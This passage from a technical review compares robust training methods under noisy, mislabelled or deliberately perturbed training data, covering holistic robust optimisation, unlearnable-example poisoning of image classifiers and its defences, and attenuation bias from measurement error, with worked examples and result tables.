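For illustration, let the loss equal the value itself and let z₀ be 0, and charge 0.1 times the squared distance from z₀ plus 1 for each unit moved. Records at 1, 2 and 100 have ordinary losses of 1, 2 and 100. Their highest penalised losses are 0.9, 1.6 and −90. The outlier had the highest loss and now has the lowest, so the same rule that kept it now removes it. (In the actual method, the prices come from an optimisation.)

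The guarantee is of a different kind too. Bennouna and Van Parys bound the clean loss of each model from above, while Nietert and colleagues bound how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. At order 1, if the variance of clean data is at most 1 in every direction, this difference is at most a constant times

L × (ρ + √(dα))

where d is the number of dimensions and L is the steepest slope of the best model's loss. The largest possible loss does not appear, so the bound is finite even if the loss is unbounded. With 1% false records in 100 dimensions, √(dα) is 1. If the best model's loss depends on only one linear combination of the inputs, a refined version replaces d with 1, and the term falls to 0.1. Apart from the constant, no method can improve on the general bound for every problem. An ordinary Wasserstein ball has no such protection, and there are simple regression problems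 in which a few false records make its excess loss infinite.

All of this depends on the limit on spread, which the modeller cannot simply measure from contaminated data. According to Nietert and colleagues, upper limits on the size of the small errors, the share of false records and the spread are enough for a valid guarantee, but loose limits weaken it. To match the best guarantee, the modeller needs to know, at least roughly, the size of the small errors and either the share of false records or the spread. This method would be a poor fit for insurance claims with no known limit on their spread.

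### The combined method on CIFAR-10

Bennouna and Van Parys also protect against statistical error by adding the KL reweighting from the previous section, and call the result holistic robust optimisation. It has a separate setting for each source of overfitting: the noise set N, the share α of false records, and the radius r for statistical error. The calculation first finds the worst distribution for noise and false records, then reweights it. In the example with five records, the first step gives losses of 2, 3, 4, 10 and 20. Reweighting with r = 0.1 raises their average from 7.8 to about 11.1.

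This order suits errors that enter after sampling. If the records are drawn from a source that is already contaminated, the two steps are reversed. For that case, Bennouna and Van Parys prove a weaker guarantee that holds only for large samples and for each model separately.

Bennouna and colleagues first tested the protection against false records on its own, using CIFAR-10. They gave 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the training images a random wrong label and trained ten networks for each of several values of α. When some labels were false, a positive α lowered the test loss, and lowered it more as their share grew, but too large an α made the results worse. The training estimate exceeded the test loss whenever α was roughly equal to or larger than the true share of false labels.

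They then combined all three problems. Each of ten trials used a random 25% of the training data (about 12,500 images), with 10% of the labels flipped. The test images contained small errors found by a ten-step search within an ℓ₂ radius of 0.1. They chose every method's settings on a held-out part of the training data. The table gives average error rates, all with the reduced training sample.

| Method | Flipped labels | Altered test images | Both | Both, worst trial |
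|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic robust training | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial training | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Adversarial training with voting | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Protection against false records only | 25.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
| ERM | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% | 55.5% |

With both kinds of corruption, the combined method's error was 4 percentage points lower than adversarial training's, and its worst trial was better than adversarial training's average. Without flipped labels, the difference was only 0.8 points, so most of the gain seems to come from handling the flipped labels.

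The voting method trains networks on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so a false record affects only some of the votes. Adding this method to adversarial training made the results worse, possibly because each network had so little data to train on.

Adversarial training and protection against false records only are both special cases of the combined method, the former with α and r both zero. With well-chosen settings, the combined method should therefore do about as well as either of them. With flipped labels and unaltered test images, its results were identical to those of protection against false records only, which suggests that tuning had switched off the other two protections. The modeller doesn't have to know in advance which kind of corruption the data contain, but has to tune three settings instead of one.

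Protection against false records lowered the error from 28.8% to 25.3%. Robust statistics would suggest that the method should do badly, because it gives more weight to high-loss records, and flipped labels usually have high losses. One possible reason for the improvement is that a large network eventually memorises false labels, which then have low losses and are among the records that the formula discards. The error rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

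The test also differs from the problem of noisy training data. The small errors were in the test images rather than the training images, and the labels were flipped at random, although the theory allows an adversary to choose the false records. These results come from the method's developers. Liu and colleagues retrained the method independently, but to study robust overfitting rather than false labels.

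The 2025 version of *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, with Ryan Lucas as a third author, moves to data with natural flaws. Bennouna, Van Parys and Lucas train neural networks on healthcare data and study the effects of noise, labelling errors and small samples. They also use the method to choose portfolios from real stock data, where the distribution of returns changes severely over time though no one has altered the records.

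## Tests on deliberately perturbed training data, and tuning the radius

The CIFAR-10 experiments described so far put the small errors in the test images. A direct test of errors in the training data is to alter the training images slightly, keep their correct labels, train a network on them and measure its accuracy on clean images. Tao and colleagues did this with six kinds of perturbation, all meant to make ordinary training fail. Some were tailored to each image, while others added the same faint pattern to every image of a class. Later papers often call such data "unlearnable examples", because people could use them to stop companies from training on their photographs without permission.

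### How small errors mislead a classifier

Tao and colleagues explain the damage with the two-class model introduced earlier, which has one strong input (average ±1) and 10,000 weak ones (average ±0.01), all independent within a class and with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier weights each input by its average in the positive class:

score = strong input + 0.01 × (sum of the weak inputs)

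The classifier predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. For a record in that class, the strong input adds 1 to the average score and the weak inputs together add 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so the average is 2. The variance of the score is also 1 + 1 = 2. The score is therefore positive with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

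When an adversary moves each weak input by 0.02 to reverse it, the best classifier for the reversed data gives each one a weight of −0.01. On clean records, the weak inputs then subtract 1 from the average score, which cancels the strong input's contribution and explains the drop to 50%.

Worst-case training with a radius of 0.02 avoids this. In the reversed data, a weak input with weight w can improve the average margin by at most 0.01|w|, but the worst error reduces the margin by 0.02|w|. Any nonzero weight therefore lowers the average worst-case margin, so training sets all the weak weights to zero. The strong input alone gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%, on clean records. With 40,000 weak inputs, ordinary training on the reversed data would be right on only 9% of them.

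An adversary can also strengthen the weak inputs by raising their averages from 0.01 to 0.03. Ordinary training then relies on them too much and gets 90% accuracy on clean data. Worst-case training with the same radius subtracts 0.02 from each average, which brings the weights on the weak inputs back to 0.01 and restores accuracy to almost 92%.

In this model, the best linear classifier for a given radius always weights each input by its average in the training data, moved towards zero by the radius and stopping at zero. That rule gives the accuracy on clean records for other radii too:

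| Training radius | Clean training data | Reversed weak inputs | Strengthened weak inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| 0.005 | 91.0% | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.03 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A radius of 0.01 is enough for the reversed data, although the errors are twice as large. If the training data were clean, that radius would make performance 8 percentage points worse.

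### Results on CIFAR-10

In the main comparison, Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255 per pixel. Adversarial training used the same ℓ∞ radius. All accuracies were measured on clean test images.

| Training method | Clean training images | Perturbed, worst of six kinds | Perturbed, best of six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.62% | 9.40% | 61.35% |
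| Ordinary, with random noise added | 94.26% | 10.52% | 63.36% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 85.18% | 82.84% | 86.74% |
| Adversarial (FAT) | 87.43% | 84.22% | 88.98% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 9.40% is no better than guessing. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to about the level it reaches on clean images. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two, such as 86.74% on one perturbed set against 85.18% on clean data, are weak evidence.

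Adding random noise of the same size during training hardly helped. This may be because random errors cancel out over thousands of inputs instead of all pushing the same way, as the worst-case errors do. In the Gaussian model, uniform noise of up to 0.02 raises the variance of each weak input from 1 to about 1.0001 and leaves its reversed average unchanged, so the best classifier barely changes.

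FAT is a variant of adversarial training that uses milder errors than a full search would find. Its training loss therefore lies further below the true inflated loss, yet it had the higher clean accuracy in most of these tests. Adversarial training doesn't seem to need its training loss to be a valid upper bound to succeed here.

The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one used to design them, and adversarial training again recovered most of the accuracy. (The exception was a random pattern for each class, which did not harm a DenseNet-121 in the first place.)

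*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) argues that networks learn the faint perturbations rather than the visible contents of a photograph because the perturbations are shortcuts. They are so simple that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart from the perturbations alone, and deep networks rely on them even when they are imperceptible. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, consider this explanation incomplete. Some effective perturbations are not linearly separable, and linear classifiers trained on perturbed images still reach over 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks can fall to 10%.

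They propose instead that the perturbations reduce the mutual information between the features a network computes from clean images and those it computes from perturbed ones. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.) Across the kinds of perturbation they compared, larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation is suggestive, but mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions.

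Deeper networks lost more accuracy in their results. One perturbation cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94% to 17%, but that of the much smaller LeNet-5 only from 81% to 73%. A modeller who suspects this kind of noise could therefore train both a small network and a large one. If the small one does better on clean data, something is probably wrong with the training images.

### The cost when the data were clean

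Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training on clean images lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, from 94.62% to 85.18%, nearly tripling the error rate. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the loss of accuracy grows by a little over 2 percentage points for every 2/255 added to the radius.

Whether adversarial training is worth the 9.4 points of accuracy it loses on clean data depends on how likely the perturbation is. For one of the six kinds of perturbation, it raised accuracy from 15.7% to 84.2%. It therefore gives higher expected accuracy if the probability that somebody perturbed the data this way is above about 12%, since 9.4/(9.4 + 68.5) ≈ 0.12. For the mildest kind, which left ordinary training at 61.35% accuracy, the threshold is 27%.

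These perturbations are also far more harmful than most measurement errors. When Zhu and colleagues perturbed the training images at random, ordinary training still reached 94.11% accuracy, only 0.34 points less than with clean images. The experiments give good evidence about the worst case but little about how often a modeller will meet it.

### Radii that are too small or too large

Knowledge of the measuring process may supply the radius. To see what happens without it, Tao and colleagues varied the training radius on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 0.5 in the ℓ₂ norm. Radii that were too small left much of the damage, and radii that were too large reduced accuracy slightly. The best radius was about 0.4 for patterns computed for a whole class and about 0.25 for perturbations tailored to single images. A radius of about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the harm from random class patterns.

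All of these are below the true limit of 0.5. At such radii the inflated loss is no longer guaranteed to exceed the clean loss, so a modeller who wants that guarantee should use a radius of at least 0.5, while one who wants the most accurate network may do better with a smaller radius. In the Gaussian model, too, a radius smaller than the full size of the errors can be enough, because training only has to discourage use of the misleading inputs.

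Zhu and colleagues give a wider range of cases. They trained a ResNet-18 at five radii on clean images and on ten kinds of perturbed images, most of them with changes of up to 8/255. These are the clean-test accuracies for clean data and four of the perturbation methods:

| Training data | Radius 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
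| AR | 17.41% | 92.45% | 89.81% | 87.09% | 84.54% |
| EM | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| REM | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| SEM | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |

For AR, the smallest positive radius removes all the damage, and increasing it to 8/255 lowers accuracy by 8 points. For SEM, the same small radius leaves accuracy below 20%. In most rows, a radius that is slightly too large lowers accuracy by a few points, but one that is slightly too small can lower it by more than 50. A larger radius is therefore safer when there is no clean data to check against.

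*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) confirmed the earlier finding. As the training radius grew, the adversarial training loss on perturbed images came to match the loss on clean ones, which suggests that the network was learning the real content again. The paper then introduced REM, a type of perturbation designed to resist adversarial training. REM and SEM resist it only up to a radius of about half their size.

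### Perturbations that survive the full radius

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) disproved researchers' general belief that perturbations could hardly harm adversarial training at an equal or larger radius. Its method, EntF, makes the features of different classes harder to tell apart instead of adding a misleading shortcut. With the perturbation and training radii both at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, EntF lowered the accuracy of adversarial training by 13.31 percentage points, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data would.

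Zhu and colleagues retested EntF and compared it with their own method, MI-UE:

| Training data | Radius 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| EntF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

The loss from EntF at 8/255 is smaller here, at 9.4 points, but still large. EntF also reverses the usual advice, because ordinary training reaches 92% on these images and every increase in the radius makes the network worse. MI-UE harms both kinds of training. On the other eight kinds of perturbation, adversarial training at 8/255 reached between 82.7% and 86.0%, so the original finding holds for most methods.

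*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar failure. Adversarial training on the perturbed images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the originals. Part of that gap is probably the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training, which the comparison doesn't measure separately.

These results are consistent with the bound on the clean loss, because the perturbations can make the average inflated loss high for every network. The earlier comparison with the best model gives no stronger guarantee, since it allows for errors of twice the radius, here 16/255. Even at 8/255, the main CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues had a robust error of 43% at its best epoch. The theory therefore allowed much larger losses than EntF and MI-UE cause. The experiments contradicted only a belief based on weaker perturbations.

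### The shape of the noise set

A suitable radius does not help if the ball has the wrong shape. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR data set has a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. Networks trained in the ordinary way use only the digit, so they do no better than chance when the test images have random digits.

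We can treat the digit as a perturbation of the photograph and ask whether adversarial training removes it. The data set's creators had tried this with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 over the whole image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and it failed. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit change in any way and kept the photograph fixed. The ranges below cover three networks.

| Noise set used in training | Accuracy with matching digits | Accuracy with random digits |
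|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9–100% | 48.8–49.1% |
| Up to 0.3 on every pixel | 99.9–100% | 49.2–51.6% |
| Any change to the digit, none to the photograph | 89.7–91.5% | 88.6–91.2% |

The noise set failed because it obscured the photograph more than the digit. A digit stays legible when every pixel changes by 0.3, but the same change can hide most of what distinguishes a car from a truck. Worst-case training therefore gave the model even less reason to rely on the photograph. Increasing the radius without changing the set's shape would not have helped, because the noise would have erased the photograph before the digit.

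Choosing the successful set required knowing in advance that the digit was the misleading part. The set also lowered performance by about 10 points on images with matching digits, so using it would be a mistake if the digits were reliable in practice.

### Choosing the radius by validation

The usual way to choose a setting such as the radius is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out records. If those records come from the same noisy source as the training data, this can lead to the wrong choice.

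The Gaussian model with reversed weak inputs shows how badly it can go wrong:

| Training radius | Accuracy on held-out records from the same source | Accuracy on clean records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 84% |

Validation on the noisy records favours a radius of zero because the weak inputs are reversed in the held-out records too, so relying on them appears to help. More records from the same source would only make the modeller more confident in the wrong choice.

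Real networks behave in much the same way. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) found that a network could fit perturbed training images almost perfectly yet do as badly on the original versions of those images as on new clean ones. This rules out statistical error as the explanation, because the originals differed from the training images only by the perturbation.

The holistic method of Bennouna and colleagues uses validation to choose the noise set N and its other parameters. When the noise is in the training data, this can work only if the validation records are free of that noise. Tao and colleagues likewise found their best radii by measuring accuracy on clean test images, which a modeller with only noisy records could not have done.

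A small clean set solves much of the problem. With 100 clean records, an accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 3 to 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell 84% from 50%, and so to detect a serious failure, but barely precise enough to tell 92% from 84%, the difference that matters when deciding whether the protection was necessary. With 1,000 records, the standard error falls to 1 to 1.6 points and both comparisons become fairly reliable. A modeller might get such a set by remeasuring a random sample with a better instrument.

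Clean records can also go into the training data. On house-number images, Tao and colleagues found that adding them improved both ordinary and adversarial training, and they recommend combining the two remedies. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of perturbation and different clean shares:

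| Clean share of the training images | Accuracy, range over three kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75.6–84.2% |
| 10% | 82.2–89.2% |
| 20% | 87.6–91.2% |

When 20% of the training images are clean, ordinary training does better than the roughly 85% accuracy that adversarial training typically reaches on fully perturbed data. But 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set is 10,000 images, and a network trained on those alone might do nearly as well, so the perturbed images may have contributed little.

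Adding clean data has limits as a remedy. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes a current belief that 20% clean data is enough to nullify such perturbations, then presents a perturbation method that still works when only part of the data is perturbed. A clean validation set would at least reveal the failure, which is a reason not to use all the clean records for training.

### Simpler defences

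Adversarial training is slow, so a faster method with the same accuracy would be preferable. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) proposes simple image compression and reports that 12 leading perturbation methods are vulnerable to it. Compression discards the fine detail that a faint pattern depends on, and it needs only one pass over the images before training.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) observes that even two-layer networks can easily fit perturbed images. To make the shortcut in these images hard to fit, it combines strong random alterations of the images with small adversarial errors computed on a simple network. This avoids the repeated searches on the large network that make adversarial training slow.

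Zhu and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10. Each range covers eight kinds of perturbation, except the one for JPEG compression, which they tested at this setting on seven.

| Defence | Clean training images | Perturbed training images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 70.6–86.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 88.2% | 81.5–88.4% |
| AVA | 89.2% | 85.1–88.7% |
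| D-VAE | 93.3% | 84.9–91.5% |
| LE | 92.3% | 84.3–90.9% |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.8% | 19.3–87.0% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 95.5% | 10.1–26.5% |

AVA, D-VAE and LE are defences designed for perturbed training images. Each loses less accuracy on clean data than adversarial training does, and its worst result is better. The same is true even of plain JPEG compression. Orthogonal projection, which keeps the network from using the most predictive simple features, works well on some perturbations and fails on others, so a defence needs testing on more than one kind of perturbation. Standard augmentation such as Cutout offers almost no protection.

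Adversarial training is no longer the obvious choice for artificial perturbations of photographs. However, alternatives such as compression do not bound the clean loss as adversarial training does, and they rely on the perturbations being faint patterns. If a camera records every picture slightly too dark, compression would leave the darkness in place, whereas an ℓ∞ ball of sufficient radius would include the correctly exposed picture.

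## When the noise is random: how the inflated loss can make a model worse

Researchers designed the perturbations in those experiments to mislead a classifier. But ordinary measurement errors, such as a thermometer's, mostly don't depend on the outcome the model has to predict, or on each other, so they almost never form the worst case. Training against the worst case can then give a worse model than ignoring the noise.

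### One input with random errors

Suppose an input x has a standard normal distribution and the target y equals x, so the ideal slope is 1. An instrument records z = x + u, where the error u is normal, independent of x, and has a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5). We predict y by θz, and the sample is so large that statistical error doesn't matter. The signed miss is (1 − θ)x − θu, so the average squared loss on the records is

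R² = (1 − θ)² + 0.25θ²

This is lowest at θ = 1/1.25 = 0.8. On clean inputs the squared error is (1 − θ)², which is 0.04 for the least-squares slope.

Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. As Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, explains, the errors spread out the recorded inputs without spreading out the outcomes, so the line through the records is too shallow. Least squares multiplies the true slope by

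1 / (1 + noise variance / variance of the true input)

If the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of that of the true input, the slope falls by 1%. If the two are equal, it falls by half. More data doesn't help, because the sample size is not in the formula.

Worst-case training flattens the line further. The average size of a normal miss is about 0.80R, so with ε = 0.5 the average inflated loss is

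R² + 0.80 · θR + 0.25θ²

The first term is lowest at 0.8, and the other two grow with θ. The minimum is at about 0.61, where the squared error on clean inputs is 0.15, almost four times that of least squares. Any positive radius pushes the slope below 0.8, and a radius large enough to cover nearly all the errors removes it altogether:

| Radius | Share of errors covered | Slope | Squared error on clean inputs |
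|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | none | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.98 | 95% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 1.29 | 99% | 0 | 1.00 |

With ε = 0.5, the perfect model's average inflated loss is 0.90, only slightly better than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero.

As with the independent errors earlier, the inflation isn't needed to prevent an underestimate, because the errors already add 0.25θ² to the training loss.

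If the model will instead receive inputs from the same noisy instrument, its squared error is R², and the best slope is 0.8. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) notes that attenuation can be ignored for such predictions. The error is 0.20 with least squares, 0.24 with worst-case training and 0.25 with the true slope of 1. Worst-case training still does worse than least squares, but by a smaller margin.

A more flexible model has the same problem. Ting trained a neural network with over 4,000 weights on 1,000 records from a straight line, and the network's predictions shrank by the same factor as least-squares predictions. A penalty on large weights did not correct this.

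### Bounded errors have the same effect

Normal noise has no upper limit, so strictly the guarantee for the clean loss doesn't apply at any finite radius. But the flattening doesn't depend on the rare large errors. If each error is instead exactly +0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability, the variance is still 0.25. The least-squares slope depends on the noise only through its variance, so it is again 0.8.

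Worst-case training with ε = 0.5 now gives a slope of about 0.60 and a clean error of 0.16. Every error lies in the noise set, so the guarantee holds, and the average inflated loss of 0.58 is above the clean loss. The model is still worse than the one from least squares. The inflated loss is computed as if every error had lowered the loss on its record, but random errors lower it on some records and raise it on others.

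### Many inputs

The gap between random and worst-case errors grows with the number of input coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. If each carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared errors add up to about 30.7, so the error vector has a length of about 5.5. This length hardly varies from image to image, so an ℓ₂ ball with radius 5 would contain practically none of the errors.

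The noise changes a linear score by a weighted sum of independent errors. These errors mostly cancel, so if the weights have an ℓ₂ norm of 1, the standard deviation of the sum is only 0.1. An error vector of the same length that points in the worst direction changes the score by 5.5, or 55 times as much. In general, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs.

If an image lies at a distance of 1 on the correct side of a linear classifier's boundary, random noise would have to move it by ten standard deviations to change the answer, which practically never happens. But with a radius of 5.5, the inflated loss counts the image as misclassified.

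The modeller could instead choose a radius of 0.3, which covers the change in this score 99.7% of the time. That may well be a better setting, but a ball of that radius no longer contains the errors, so the guarantee is lost. The 99.7% also applies only to weights chosen independently of these particular errors, and training fits the weights to data that contains them.

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives conditions where the ordinary test error goes to zero as features are added, but the error under worst-case input changes grows without limit.

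Sometimes worst-case training gives a good model but a loose bound on its loss. Suppose 100 instruments each record the earlier input x with independent noise of variance 0.25. Their errors nearly cancel, and least squares gives a total slope of 0.998. Worst-case training with an ℓ₂ radius of 5, the typical length of the vector of 100 errors, gives 0.96. Its bound on the average loss is 0.28, although the clean loss is below 0.002.

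### Correcting the inputs

The optimistic (min-min) rule that Blanchet and colleagues propose for errors made before training works well in the example with one input. The noise set still has ε = 0.5, but each miss is now *reduced* as far as the possible errors allow. Minimising the resulting squared loss gives a slope of about 0.90 for normal noise. If the errors are exactly ±0.5, the slope is 1, because no other slope fits every record with errors of at most 0.5. With the same information about the noise, the pessimistic rule gives slopes of 0.61 and 0.60, respectively.

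Deming regression is a more general version of total least squares. It chooses a slope θ and a corrected input x̃ for every record to minimise the sum of

(y − θx̃)² / (error variance of y) + (z − x̃)² / (error variance of z)

The modeller must know the ratio of the two variances. Plain total least squares assumes they are equal, but the outcomes here are exact, so it gives a slope of 0.88. With the correct ratio, the slope is 1.

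If the modeller knows the noise variance, an even simpler correction is to subtract it from the variance of the recorded inputs before computing the slope. The recorded inputs have a variance of 1.25, of which 0.25 is noise, so the corrected slope is 1/(1.25 − 0.25) = 1. Even with an inexact noise variance, the correction beats least squares on clean inputs for any assumed value up to about 0.42, but a guess of 0.5 gives a slope of 1.33 and a clean error of 0.11.

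| Method | What the modeller must know | Slope | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Inflated loss, ε = 0.5 | A limit on each error | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Optimistic rule, ε = 0.5 | A limit on each error | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Total least squares | Ratio of the error variances (taken as 1) | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
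| Known-variance correction | Noise variance | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

The noise variance is often available. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) points out that manufacturers usually publish a sensor's noise distribution in its datasheet, and that organisations that add noise to data for privacy often disclose how they did it. Otherwise, the modeller can measure some items twice. If the errors are independent, the noise variance is half the variance of the difference between the two readings.

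Ting extends Deming regression to neural networks by having gradient descent adjust every training input along with the weights. On simulated data with one input and as much noise as signal, an ordinary network's predictions shrank by half, while the corrected network's did not shrink on average. With three related inputs at the same noise level, the method only partly corrected the shrinkage, and predictions kept about 0.7 of their true range, against 0.2 for the ordinary network. The method needs the error variances of both inputs and outcomes, and it adds one unknown for every input of every record.

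Removing the shrinkage can increase the squared error. When noise and signal are equally large, a slope of 1 has twice the squared error of the attenuated slope on new noisy inputs. An astronomer counting very metal-poor stars may accept the larger error because shrinkage makes the rarest stars look ordinary, but one who wants the best guess for each star probably should not.

Optimism can also lead to a bad fit. In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) fitted a line to data with a few outliers, using a method that could move points but incurred a penalty based on the distance. When the penalty grew with the square of the distance, the method moved all the points towards each other and found the wrong line. With a penalty that grew more slowly at longer distances, it moved only the outliers and found the right line.

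A modeller who knows the full noise distribution can combine it with a worst-case approach. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, draw a Wasserstein ball around the noisy records and keep the clean distributions that would fall inside it after the known noise is added. They warn that simply making the ball wide enough to include the clean distribution can be overly conservative. Van Parys (2021), in *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data*, also derives robust estimates for noisy data and shows that they are tractable in several settings.

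### Averaging over random noise

When the noise occurs in use rather than in the training data, the average loss over random errors is a natural replacement for the largest loss. Wang, Webb and Rainforth, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, train on this average by adding fresh random noise to each input every time the network trains on it, which takes no longer than ordinary training. They object that the worst case gives no information about the rest of the ball. A medical classifier might withstand every allowed error on 80% of scans and still fail often under random noise on the others.

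They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them with uniform random noise and with worst-case errors found by PGD. A limit of 0.157 on their rescaled pixels is roughly equivalent to the usual 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Random noise up to 0.157 | Random noise up to 0.5 | Worst-case errors up to 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
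| Random noise up to 0.157 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Random noise up to 0.5 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD), 0.157 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Training with random noise that matched the test noise gave accuracy about 4 percentage points higher than adversarial training, and adversarial training was about six times slower. Under the stronger random noise, adversarial training still beat ordinary training by 28.5 points, although its radius was less than a third of the noise limit.

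These results don't apply to training records that are already noisy. In the example with one input, adding further noise of variance 0.25 to the records raises their variance to 1.5 and lowers the slope to 0.67. Such added noise therefore makes attenuation worse for least squares, although Ting maintains that it leaves attenuation unchanged.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) requires a model to withstand most errors instead of all of them, a standard between the average and the worst case. The modeller chooses a distribution for the errors and a small share of them to disregard. For the linear score with 3,072 inputs, disregarding the most harmful 1% of random errors reduces the shift to guard against from 5.5 to 0.23. The theory in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, in the high-dimensional settings it studies, such classifiers match the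 best possible accuracy on clean data and need no more training data than ERM, while adversarial training can need arbitrarily more. However, like plain averaging, this approach adds errors to the recorded input and does not undo the ones already there.

### The 2026 noise-tolerance study

In *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning* (ICLR 2026), Dakhmouche, Lunati and Gorji tested worst-case training on random noise. They trained a neural network on simulated solutions of the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations to predict a fluid's later state from its initial state. They added noise to 30% of the training data and compared ordinary squared-error training with training on the worst case over an order-2 Wasserstein ball.

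The two methods had similar test errors with Gaussian noise, but worst-case training did significantly worse with Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors.

Both results are plausible. Dakhmouche and colleagues put the noise in the *outcomes*, where random errors cause no attenuation and tend to average out, so squared-error training left little to correct under Gaussian noise. Cauchy noise has infinite variance, so the noisy distribution is infinitely far from the clean one in the order-2 distance and no radius is large enough. The worst case also gives the most extreme records even more influence.

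They also explain this theoretically. Small noise changes the squared loss by a sum of positive and negative terms that partly cancel. For the robust loss, they prove an upper limit on the change that depends on the average absolute error, where nothing cancels. An upper limit doesn't prove that the robust loss is more sensitive.

The study provides less evidence about the inflated loss than its conclusion might suggest. Its order-2 ball shares one budget among all the records, and the noise was not in the inputs. The worst-case formula also relies on conditions that the network does not meet, and the researchers deliberately used it anyway to see whether it would help. They tested worst-case training only on this task and left it out of their later experiments on waves and electricity use because it had done poorly. The study is good evidence that worst-case training doesn't automatically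 protect against random noise, but it doesn't measure how much harm per-point inflation does.

### What the upper bound is still worth

The alternatives work well when their assumptions about the noise hold. Bennouna and Van Parys assume only that the noise lies in a bounded set, so the errors may depend on the outcome. If they do, a correction for random noise can do harm.

Suppose the outcome is x plus or minus 0.5, at random, and a technician who has seen the outcome shifts each reading of x by the same amount. The recorded inputs and outcomes now agree perfectly, so ordinary training gives a slope of 1 and a loss of zero, although the clean loss is 0.25. Subtracting a noise variance of 0.25, as if the errors were independent, gives a slope of 1.25 and raises the clean loss to 0.31. Worst-case training with ε = 0.5 gives a slope of 1 and a loss of 0.25, which equals the clean loss. The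 errors are the same size as in the earlier ±0.5 example and differ only in what they depend on.

The bound is also useful when underestimating the loss is much worse than overestimating it, as for an engineer who must show that a design stays within a safety limit. Because the bound holds for every model, we can choose the slope by least squares or a correction and compute the average inflated loss only for the report. This avoids the damage to the slope in the example with normal noise, though the average inflated loss for the least-squares slope is 0.65, a very conservative figure.

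Another advantage of the worst-case approach, according to Bertsimas and Copenhaver, is that it makes it easier to analyse whether an estimate converges to the right answer as data accumulate, which is a complex question for total least squares. But with a fixed radius, the worst-case estimate may converge to the wrong answer. In the example with normal noise, the slope converges to 0.61.

### Signs for choosing a method

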